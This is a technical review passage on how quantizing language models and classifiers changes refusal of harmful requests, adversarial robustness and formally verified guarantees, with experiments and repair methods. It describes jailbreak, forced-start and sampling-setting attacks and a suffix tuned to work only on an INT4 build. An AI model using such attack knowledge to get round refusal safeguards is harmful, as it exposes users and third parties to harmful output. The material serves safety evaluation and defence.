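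Sample size limits what either study can establish about a single group. If 15% of the answers to 100 questions about a group flip, with either direction equally likely, the standard error of the shift is about 3.9 points. A 7-point change for that group could then be due to chance, even if the full test has thousands of questions.

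## Experiments on why quantization changes refusal, and on preventing it

An audit of a finished build can show that refusal has changed, but not why. Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly, and a chat model's refusals might be sensitive to any change of that size. If so, each model would tend to shift in its own direction, regardless of which 4-bit build was tested. Another possible explanation is that the direction depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, so two builds of the same model could shift in opposite directions. Kaya tested these explanations by adding artificial errors of the same size to the original weights and measuring refusal again.

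### Two opposite shifts at 4 bits

The study used three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya made the main quantized builds with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. By default, mlx-lm rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values and stores one scale and one offset for every 64 weights, using 4.5 bits per weight in total.

Two tests measured refusal. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied. Refusal is weakest here because the tokens that usually decide it are already fixed. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get around refusal, and began the reply itself. The models used greedy decoding with a limit of 128 tokens, and a judge model labelled whether each reply did what the request asked.

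| Change in compliance at 4 bits, points | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only two of these shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 compliant replies lost and 13 gained.

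The 8-bit builds served as the null comparison. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, but the 8-bit builds exactly reproduced only 7 to 35% of the original model's forced-start replies. They also changed 3 to 10% of the judged labels, though the net shifts were small (+0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points) and not significant. The 4-bit builds changed 8 to 19% of the labels, so about half of those changes would probably have occurred even with a build that had no net effect.

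The direction of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is more certain than its size. Kaya also labelled pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them, and by those labels the rise was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. About 4.4 points come from the 101 pairs in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently, and Kaya checked all of these. The rest is extrapolated from 50 other pairs, half of which stood for about 16 prompts each. The judge found less harm than Kaya did, partly because many replies reached the token limit soon after they started to comply.

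Llama's lower compliance doesn't mean that quantization made it better at recognising harm. It refused plain, harmless requests about as often as before, but its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Kaya had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for multiple tests. The shift also depended on Llama opening the reply itself. When Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference between the original and the quantized build shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant.

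Kaya first saw the free-start effects on 200 other prompts, where Llama's compliance fell by 14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's rose by 10.0. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's shift held up but Qwen3-4B's shrank to 3.8 points. Without the new prompts, Kaya would have reported a third shift that may not exist.

### Artificial errors of the same size

The quantized build contains *W* + *E* in place of each original weight *W*, where *E* is the rounding error. Kaya created further models by changing *E*. The table shows how each change would affect the errors in the first section's INT4 example, and the measured shifts in compliance.

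| Error added to the original | Example with four weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | 0, +0.01, +0.04, −0.03 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | 0, −0.01, −0.04, +0.03 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +0.04, −0.03, 0, +0.01 | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | random numbers of the same overall size | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |
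| Half size | 0, +0.005, +0.02, −0.015 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0, +0.02, +0.08, −0.06 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the error alone does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant, since mirrored and random errors of the same size did not have that effect. The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and the mirrored errors moved both models in the opposite direction from the real build. Neither mirrored shift is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build's shift.

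Simple arithmetic can explain this pattern. When the errors are small, each weight's error changes the model's margin between refusing and complying by roughly the error times the margin's sensitivity to that weight, and the total change is roughly the sum of these effects. Reversing the sign of every error therefore reverses the sign of the sum, and halving every error halves it. Shuffling the errors gives a different sum each time, and these sums average about zero.

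In terms of the margin model, the real error acts more like an offset than like noise. Noise can also shift a rate, but reversing the signs of the error would not change its average effect. Up to a third of Llama's shift may likewise not depend on the sign of the error, since the average of its real and mirrored shifts is −3.3 points, with an interval from −6.6 to 0.0.

Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error, but this does not show that rounding errors in general affect refusal differently from other errors of the same size. The random versions of Llama had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is nearly three, but six random versions are too few to establish how unusual either shift is. The shuffled versions of Llama, taken alone, also averaged −4.8 points,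 almost half the real shift. A simpler explanation also fits the results: every pattern of errors has its own effect on refusal, and the two real builds happened to have large ones.

### Why each build needs its own test

Changing the quantization method or group size produces a new pattern of errors, so a result for one build may not hold for another. Results from Kaya's other builds confirm this. The table also gives the loss of likelihood, which is the average drop per token in the log-probability that a model assigns to the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

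| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B shift | Likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B shift | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | 0.080 | +1.0 | 0.032 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | excluded | 9.335 | −5.2 | 0.043 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | 0.265 | −16.0 | 0.069 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 | not comparable |
| Half-size error | not a real format | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |

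Bits per weight do not predict the shift in compliance, since AWQ and the default format use the same number but only one of them changed Llama's compliance. The loss in likelihood does not predict it either. MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most on Qwen2.5-3B (apart from the GPTQ build, which did not work) but left compliance almost unchanged. Llama with the half-size error lost only 0.005 of log-likelihood per token, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity on those replies, but complied 5.8 points less often, a change that a developer who checked only perplexity would probably miss.

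Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly, which is consistent with Kadadekar's finding that such builds kept their refusal rates. It still changed 15.8% of the labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama. Nothing in the study explains why this format did better, so this result doesn't justify skipping the test for another Q4_K_M build.

Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters are enough to show that such shifts exist, but not how common they are. Kaya ran the full set of artificial errors only in the two cases where a shift had already appeared. Four of these errors were also tried on Qwen3-4B with a forced start, and they changed its compliance by at most 1.1 points. Larger models may have wider margins and shift less, which the study can't test. It also used greedy decoding, whereas most services sample. At a temperature of 0.7, two forced-start runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B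 disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 18.1%. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction. Llama's Q8_0 build complied 2.8 points less often, which would have been significant without the correction.

### The refusal direction survives quantization

Instead of testing every build, developers could check that the internal mechanism behind refusal is intact. At each layer and token, a language model's internal state is a list of numbers. Researchers can average these states separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a candidate for the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing the refusal direction from a model's states stops it from refusing, and that adding it makes the model refuse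 harmless requests.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the refusal direction in 8-bit LLM.int8() and AWQ versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model, and its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.99 and 0.996. Removing it reduced refusal and adding it increased refusal, so the quantized models still used it.

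They argue that this is why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones, whose refusal directions changed more. But their table of attack results covers only the original and pruned models, so it doesn't show whether the quantized builds refused as often as before. In Kadadekar's audit, the direction hardly changed even in builds that had lost many refusals, so these quantized builds may have lost some too.

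An invented example shows how a model can stop refusing some harmful requests even though its refusal direction is unchanged. Suppose a model refuses when its state lies more than 0.5 along the refusal direction. Harmful prompts average 3.0 and harmless ones −1.0, a difference of 4.0. If quantization lowers every prompt's position by 0.8, the averages become 2.2 and −1.8. The difference is still 4.0, and the direction, which is computed from that difference, is unchanged. But a disguised harmful request that was at 1.0 is now at 0.2, below the threshold, so the model complies.

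Kaya measured these positions and found that they move, but that the movement predicts behaviour poorly. In the forced start, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B moved towards compliance by 0.80 on average. One of the Gaussian versions moved by 0.66 and the MXFP4 build by 0.61, but neither became more compliant. The 4-bit build moved further in the free start, by 1.42, where its compliance did not rise. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the movement did not correlate significantly with the change in compliance.

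Llama's positions fitted slightly better, with a correlation of −0.54 across 14 versions (p = 0.047). But the version with double-size errors had the largest drop in compliance even though its position moved towards compliance. Refusal must therefore depend on more than the position along this one direction at the start of the reply.

### Lost updates and unlearning

Rounding can also undo some of the changes a developer made in the last stage of training. The number line below shows part of an INT4 grid with a scale of 0.1. The circles are permitted values, and the vertical bars are the boundaries between them.

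```
 0.20        0.25        0.30        0.35        0.40
  o-----------|-----------o-----------|-----------o
                            ^    ^
                           0.31 0.33
```

Suppose that quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If further training lowers a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both values round to 0.30, so the update vanishes in the quantized build. If a weight starts exactly on a permitted value, any update smaller than half a step, here 0.05, will vanish. Rounding can also enlarge an update when the weight is near the midpoint between two permitted values. A change from 0.26 to 0.24 moves the rounded value from 0.30 to 0.20, which makes the update five times as large.

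If the permitted values are 0.10 apart and weights are spread evenly between them, an update of 0.02 disappears four times out of five and becomes 0.10 one time in five. The average change is still 0.02, but it comes from a few large jumps. In Kaya's default 4-bit builds, the rounding error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the size of the matrix, so updates much smaller than that can easily get lost.

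This matters for unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as private information. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that unlearning had removed. Lost updates are a plausible cause if unlearning changes many weights slightly, but they may not be the whole explanation, because the average update survives quantization. Whatever the cause, a quantized build may still reveal the information even when a test shows that the original model no longer does.

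Safety training might fade in the same way, moving a model back towards its less cautious state before that training. But this can't explain every shift in refusal, because it would make quantized models comply more, and Llama-3.2-3B complied less.

### Repairing a build after quantization

Several groups have developed ways to preserve refusal in a compressed model. The results below all come from those groups, not from independent replications.

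*Q-resafe* begins with an assessment of the damage. It reports that the share of harmful AdvBench requests on which Llama-2-7B-Chat complied rose from 0.3% to 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ quantization. These figures are not comparable. The first is for ordinary use, while the second is for an attack that changes the sampling settings to make a harmful reply more likely. The paper also gives the original's results under the same attack, some of which are:

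| Sampling setting | Original | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Only the 200 most probable tokens | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Only the most probable tokens that together hold 70% of the probability | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

Across the paper's six settings, the like-for-like rise at 4 bits was 4.5 to 17.3 points, which is substantial but far below the 42 points implied by the headline figures. The 8-bit build did nearly as badly as the 4-bit one, which is odd if rounding was the cause, because rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits. A difference in software or prompt format may have contributed.

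The assessment also covers three methods that fine-tune the model as part of quantizing it. When the tuning data consisted of ten harmful requests with compliant answers, the 4-bit Llama builds complied with 71 to 85% of AdvBench requests. The full-precision model complied with 50% after fine-tuning on similar data. With 100 examples, the full-precision model complied with 80% and the 4-bit builds with 82 to 96%. Most of this damage therefore comes from the tuning data. When the tuning data consisted of harmless conversations, the builds complied with 17 to 43% of requests. The paper gives no result for a full-precision model tuned on the same conversations, so the effects of tuning and rounding can't be separated in this case.

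To repair a build, the developers give it and the original model the same prompts, then train the build to prefer the original's replies to its own. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on pairs of better and worse replies. They change only the weights that seem most important for safety. The importance score for a weight *w* is |*w* × *g*|, where *g* is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as *w* changes. By default, the repair updates the top 60% of weights and rounds the updates to the build's format.

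After this repair, the 4-bit Llama build tuned on harmless conversations complied with 1.8% of AdvBench requests, and the one tuned on ten harmful examples complied with 13.5%. The build tuned on harmless conversations lost only a little general quality. It scored 69.7% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, compared with 71.4% for the original. Neither benchmark tests whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests.

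Most of the benefit seems to come from DPO rather than from the choice of weights. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of data reduced compliance to 2.4% for one type of build and 1.5% for another, and the selective repair reduced it to 2.4% and 1.6%. Selecting weights cut the time to 1.2 GPU-hours, from 3.8 and 9.6.

For AWQ builds, *Q-resafe* uses a different repair that needs no training. It keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. Under the sampling attack, the repaired 4-bit Llama build stayed within 1.3 points of the original in all six settings. This repair reduces the memory saving. For example, if 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest used 4, the average would be 11.2 bits per weight.

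### Building safety into the quantization step

Wee and colleagues change what the quantization method optimises. Some methods for rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits first rescale and rotate the numbers in each layer. These transformations cancel out at full precision, but they change which values the rounding damages. Software usually chooses them to keep the build's predictions close to the original's. The contrastive alignment loss adds a second aim, which is to keep the build away from the base model, the version that existed before training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The loss is

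*L* = KL(original, build) − α × KL(base, build),

where KL is the KL divergence and α, set to 0.75, controls the strength of the push. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the original considers most probable, and the second covers the 500 on which the original and the base model differ most.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives one a probability of 0.7 while the base model gives it 0.3. A build that gives it 0.6 has a slightly lower KL divergence from the original (0.022) than one that gives it 0.8 (0.028). But the contrastive loss is much lower at 0.8, because that is further from the base model. The loss would keep falling as the probability approached 1, so pushing the build too hard away from the base model can ruin it. When Wee and colleagues set α to 1 and applied the push to the whole vocabulary, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Limiting the push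 to the 500 most affected tokens kept perplexity at 8.4.

The experiment compared the new loss with the standard one in OSTQuant, an existing transformation method. It measured safety by the score on SafetyBench and accuracy by the average over 11 general tests.

| Model | Safety: original | Standard loss | Contrastive loss | Accuracy: original | Standard loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
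| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

Safety rose by 2.6 points on one model and by less than a point on the other two, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the three. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score moved up and down by a point or more as the researchers varied α, and was highest at 0.75. The 2.6-point gain may therefore partly reflect a lucky choice of α.

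SafetyBench is also a weak test of refusal, since the abliterated Llama in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues scored as well on it as the original. Wee and colleagues also report a more relevant result, that their Qwen2-7B build resisted AdvBench attacks better than the other builds they tested. They discuss the repair from *Q-resafe* but left it out of their main comparison.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes keeping some weights at 16 bits and rounding the others to 4, without further training. The method uses the average squared gradient to measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, both on AdvBench (for safety) and on ordinary instructions (for general ability). A weight's safety score is its sensitivity on AdvBench minus a multiple of its sensitivity on ordinary instructions. A similar fairness score uses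 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The weights with the highest combined scores stay at 16 bits.

The paper reports that this preserves more of the model's safety and fairness, with little loss of other abilities. Protecting 1% of the weights raises average storage from 4 to 4.12 bits per weight, and protecting 10% raises it to 5.2, not counting scales and a record of which weights are protected. Because the method uses AdvBench to choose the weights, a good AdvBench score afterwards would be weak evidence that the model handles other harmful requests well. Kaya's results also suggest that protecting a few weights may have a limited effect. If a shift in refusal is the sum of small contributions from many weights, protecting a few removes only those weights' contributions.

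Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to restore the safety that a model loses when a developer fine-tunes it for a new task. Before fine-tuning, they find a boundary in each layer that separates the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. While quantizing the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers to keep the states for harmless prompts as they were and to move the states for harmful prompts to the harmful side of the boundary.

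The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on general instructions with up to 20% harmful examples mixed in. At 20%, the fine-tuned model had a harmful score of 51.0% on a subset of AdvBench, and the repaired 8-bit build had 11.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 47.9% to 47.3%. With the best other defence that Tan and colleagues tried, the harmful score was 19.6%. They didn't quantize the models with other defences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added safety objective.

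Since Q-realign starts from a damaged model, its results don't show that it would prevent an ordinary build from losing refusals. But by choosing the scaling and clipping used in quantization, Tan and colleagues cut harmful replies by 40 points while changing general accuracy by less than one point. An 8-bit build is therefore a suitable no-change baseline only if its maker was trying to reproduce the original's behaviour.

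## Adversarial robustness and formally verified guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photo of a cat with small pixel changes that make a classifier label it "dog". A model is robust at an input if no change up to a given size alters its decision. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change, for example to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Robustness to distribution shift means a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data for ordinary reasons, such as fog or a new camera.

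Most research on how quantization affects adversarial robustness and formally verified guarantees concerns small image classifiers. For language models, the closest equivalent to an adversarial attack on a classifier is a jailbreak, which the refusal audits covered.

### How rounding absorbs or enlarges a change

Rounding a network's activations can erase a small change in the input, but it can also enlarge a change that pushes an activation across a rounding boundary, as in the batch effects of LLM.int8().

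Lin, Gan and Han (2019) tested which effect is stronger in *Defensive Quantization*. They altered 128 small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset by 1 to 8 levels per pixel and compared a classifier's activations on the clean and altered images after its first layer. Rounding to 3 bits brought the activations closer together when the change was at most about 3 levels, and pushed them further apart when it was larger. The differences also grew from layer to layer, and grew faster with fewer bits. A change small enough for rounding to absorb in the image can therefore be too large to absorb by the time it reaches the deeper layers.

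The remedy limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that each magnify by up to 1.5 could together magnify a difference 58 times. Lin and colleagues added a penalty during training that keeps each layer's constant near one. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack:

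| Bits per activation | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8%, 39.3% | 95.9%, 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7%, 30.2% | 95.8%, 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9%, 19.0% | 95.8%, 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8%, 14.1% | 95.6%, 51.3% |

With ordinary training, rounding to 5 bits lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on clean images and by 9.1 points under attack, so a test on clean images alone would have missed the loss. Training with the penalty removed that loss. Most of the improvement came from the training method, because the full-precision network gained 9.8 points and rounding to 5 bits added only 2.7 more.

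### Robustness that disappears under a better attack

Lin and colleagues measured the robustness lost to ordinary quantization with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a weak attack. FGSM calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) reports that a full-precision ResNet-18 classifier kept 7.6% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD.

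Some early results suggested that very low precision protects a network. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, reported that networks with 1-bit weights and activations resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks did. They knew about gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient, and tried to use networks without it. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, concluded that quantization gives no robust protection and causes severe gradient masking.

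Gupta and Ajanthan found two signs of gradient masking in binary networks. Running the PGD attack for more steps did not make it more successful, and adversarial images made with a full-precision network's gradients fooled the binary network more often than images made with the binary network's own gradients.

One cause is extreme confidence. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 40 in score. The rival's probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. The gradient is proportional to the gap between this probability and 1, so it becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 10 cuts the lead to 4 and restores a gap of 0.018, while the classifier's choice stays the same. Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the scores in this way, which changed accuracy under PGD as follows:

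| CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 78.0% | 0.0% |

They also compared networks trained on adversarial examples. Under the most effective attack on each, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and three binary ones kept 39.3 to 42.1%, so the binary networks were less robust. Masking does not occur in all binary networks, however. Those for ImageNet, a larger set of photos, usually keep their first and last layers in floating point, and ordinary attacks succeeded on these networks.

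An evaluator who runs the same attack on a model and its compressed version can mistake a less effective attack for a more robust model. Reusing stored adversarial examples is no better, because Bernhard and colleagues found that they transfer poorly between precisions. Agnihotri and colleagues exploited a similar difference when they optimised a suffix to work on an INT4 language model but fail on the original. A fair comparison needs an attack adapted to each version.

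### Distribution shift

Shifts in the input such as blur or fog can make quantization change more of a model's answers, even though nobody chose them to defeat that model. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested eight image and text classifiers. They made 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point builds with TensorFlow Lite and CoreML, Google's and Apple's tools for running models on phones. They compared each build with its original on data like that used in training and on 42 shifted sets. The shifts included artificial ones, such as noise added to photos, and natural ones, such as wildlife photos from new cameras.

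| 8-bit build | Test images | Change in accuracy, points | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, TensorFlow Lite | Handwritten digits | −0.04 | 14 |
| | Digits with fog | +0.78 | 542 |
| ResNet-20, CoreML | CIFAR-10 | +0.36 | 181 |
| | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | −2.67 | 499 |
| | CIFAR-10 with zoom blur | +1.98 | 392 |

Quantization changed 0.14% of LeNet-1's predictions on images without fog and 5.42% on foggy ones, although the model's accuracy rose slightly. Hu and colleagues report that distribution shift increased the change in accuracy by up to 3.03 points. This largest increase was for ResNet-20, which gained 0.36 points on familiar images and lost 2.67 on noisy ones.

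More predictions changed on shifted data than on familiar data in 241 of 294 comparisons. These are raw counts, and some shifted sets are larger than the familiar ones, which inflates the difference. But in the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite builds of the two CIFAR-10 networks, 33 of 38 shifts produced fewer changes than the familiar images did.

A poor conversion can affect accuracy more than a distribution shift does. The 8-bit TensorFlow Lite build of DenseNet-121, one of the wildlife classifiers, lost 19.0 points of accuracy on familiar photos and 10.9 on photos from new cameras. CoreML's 8-bit build of the same network lost 8.3 and 5.2 points, respectively.

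The predictions that changed were mostly uncertain ones, as the margin model predicts. In one ResNet-20 example, the original model's top probability was below 80% on 79% of the inputs where a build disagreed with it, but on only 8% of a sample of inputs where the two agreed. Shifted data probably changes more predictions because it produces more near-ties between the original model's top classes.

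Hu and colleagues also tried to reduce the disagreements. In 10 of 12 comparisons, quantization changed accuracy no more after quantization-aware training than after ordinary training. Retraining the original model on the inputs where it disagreed with the quantized one did not reduce the total number of disagreements, because new ones replaced the old.

### What a verified guarantee covers

Adversarial attacks can only disprove robustness, since an attack may fail even when the network isn't robust. Formal verification is an attempt to prove a property for every input in a region. A robustness guarantee might be that the network always answers "7" when every pixel is within 2 levels of its value in a given image. The guarantee rules out exceptions inside the region but doesn't cover inputs outside it.

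A robustness proof applies only to the version of the network that was verified. Most verification tools treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but devices use floating-point numbers or numbers with only a few bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, explain that a property of one version need not hold for the others. Even 32-bit arithmetic can break a guarantee, and they cite Jia and Rinard, who constructed adversarial examples for a floating-point network after a verifier had proved the real-number version robust.

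A guarantee proved for a full-precision model can fail after quantization, even when the model is a single neuron. Suppose the neuron computes the score 0.34*x*₁ − 0.26*x*₂ and outputs "yes" when the score is positive, and that both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The score is lowest when *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 1.1, where it equals 0.306 − 0.286, or 0.02. This proves that every input in the region gets a "yes". Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3 and −0.3, which changes the score at the same point to 0.27 − 0.33, or −0.06, and the output to "no".

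Using more bits does not always help. In this example, each doubling of the step between permitted values corresponds to one bit fewer:

| Step | Weights | Lowest score in the region | Always "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact) | 0.34, −0.26 | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.35, −0.25 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.30, −0.30 | −0.06 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.40, −0.20 | 0.14 | yes |

The coarsest grid happens to round both weights in a direction that favours "yes". In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed that whole networks can also gain or lose robustness as the number of bits rises. A proof for an 8-bit build therefore doesn't cover a 6-bit build, or the reverse, and a real-valued network's robustness or lack of it doesn't reliably carry over to its quantized versions. They built a tool that checks the exact low-bit computation and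 applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits. Compared with this tool, methods designed for real-valued networks often reached false conclusions about the quantized versions, both when proving robustness and when looking for attacks.

### When the guarantee survives

An evaluator can sometimes carry a guarantee over without verifying the build from scratch. Let *M* be the verified margin, which is the smallest margin the original has anywhere in the region. Let *E* be the largest amount by which quantization can change the margin at any input in the region. The build's margin is then at least *M* − *E* everywhere, so the guarantee survives if

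*M* > *E*.

In the neuron example, rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes the score by −0.04*x*₁ − 0.04*x*₂. This change is largest when both inputs are 1.1, where it lowers the score by 0.088. The verified margin is only 0.02, so the condition fails. If the neuron also added a constant 0.1 to its score, the verified margin would be 0.12 and the guarantee would still hold. The build's lowest score would be 0.04.

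The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a constant of 0.065, the verified margin is 0.085, slightly less than *E*, so the condition fails even though the build's score never falls below 0.005. The largest error and the smallest margin occur at different inputs, but the condition assumes they occur at the same one.

A classifier with several classes needs a larger margin. If quantization can change each class's score by at most δ, one score can fall by δ while another rises by δ. The gap between them can shrink by 2δ, so the condition becomes *M* > 2δ. This is stricter than the statistical margin model, which uses the typical error to estimate how many decisions flip, because a guarantee must allow for the worst error at every input.

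In a deep network, calculating a useful *E* is hard. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) derives a bound that follows the error from one layer to the next. For rounded weights and activation functions that don't magnify differences, it amounts to

error after a layer ≤ *A* × (error before it) + *B*,

where *A* is the most that the layer's original weights can magnify a difference, and *B* is the largest new error that its rounded weights can add. If *A* is 2 and *B* is 0.01 in every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. Real errors partly cancel, but the bound can't assume that they will. Rounding the activations would add a further term to each layer. Keeping *A* near one, as the training penalty in *Defensive Quantization* aims to do, would also keep this bound small.

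### The difficulty of verifying the build itself

The alternative is to verify the low-bit network directly. Verifiers for real-valued networks exploit the fact that common activation functions consist of a few straight pieces. Rounding breaks these pieces into many flat steps, which makes the usual methods very slow.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the conditions can refer to individual bits of the output. Most computer scientists believe this is harder than verifying a real-valued network against linear conditions, such as "score A exceeds score B", which is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample to an NP-complete problem of this kind, but no known method solves every such problem quickly. Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to quantization.

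Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute that reading and attribute it to the richer language for stating conditions. They prove that at a fixed precision, verification remains NP-complete with either kind of condition. The original proof also relies on numbers whose bit length can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which no 4-bit or 8-bit build has. In theory, then, quantization doesn't make verification easier, but for ordinary builds it doesn't raise the complexity class either.

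Model size is the main practical limit on verification. Henzinger and colleagues tested their improved method on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. When each pixel could change by up to 1 level, the method could determine whether the classifier was robust for all the images they checked, but with changes of up to 4 levels, it could do so for only 56%. The better of two earlier versions could do so for 93% and 1%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B has about 150,000 times as many parameters.

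### Recent work on comparing a network with its quantized copy

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) calculate proven limits on how far a quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's. The sufficient condition depends on this difference. They represent all the values a neuron could take as a central value plus uncertain terms, and each uncertain rounding step adds another term. They track these representations through both networks and subtract one result from the other.

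The tests covered ten ACAS Xu networks, which give advice for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or roughly 13,000 parameters. The table gives the width of the interval guaranteed to contain the output error, averaged over the 6-bit, 8-bit and 10-bit versions. All the tests used regions around a single input.

| Largest change to each input | Debbas and colleagues, tighter method | Earlier symbolic method |
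|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The new method took 0.38 seconds on average, but its intervals became about 500 times as wide when the permitted change grew from 0.012 to 0.102. Most of that width must come from the approximations the method makes in each network rather than from quantization. At a change of 0.074, the interval was almost the same at 6 and 10 bits, although rounding steps are 16 times as large at 6 bits. When larger changes are permitted, a quantized build could therefore be very close to its original without the method being able to prove it.

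Other recent work also uses small networks or weaker guarantees. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) covers networks that process graphs, and one of its 8-bit examples has a single layer with five hidden features. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes SimCert, a method from the same year that certifies only that a compressed network is probably similar to its original.

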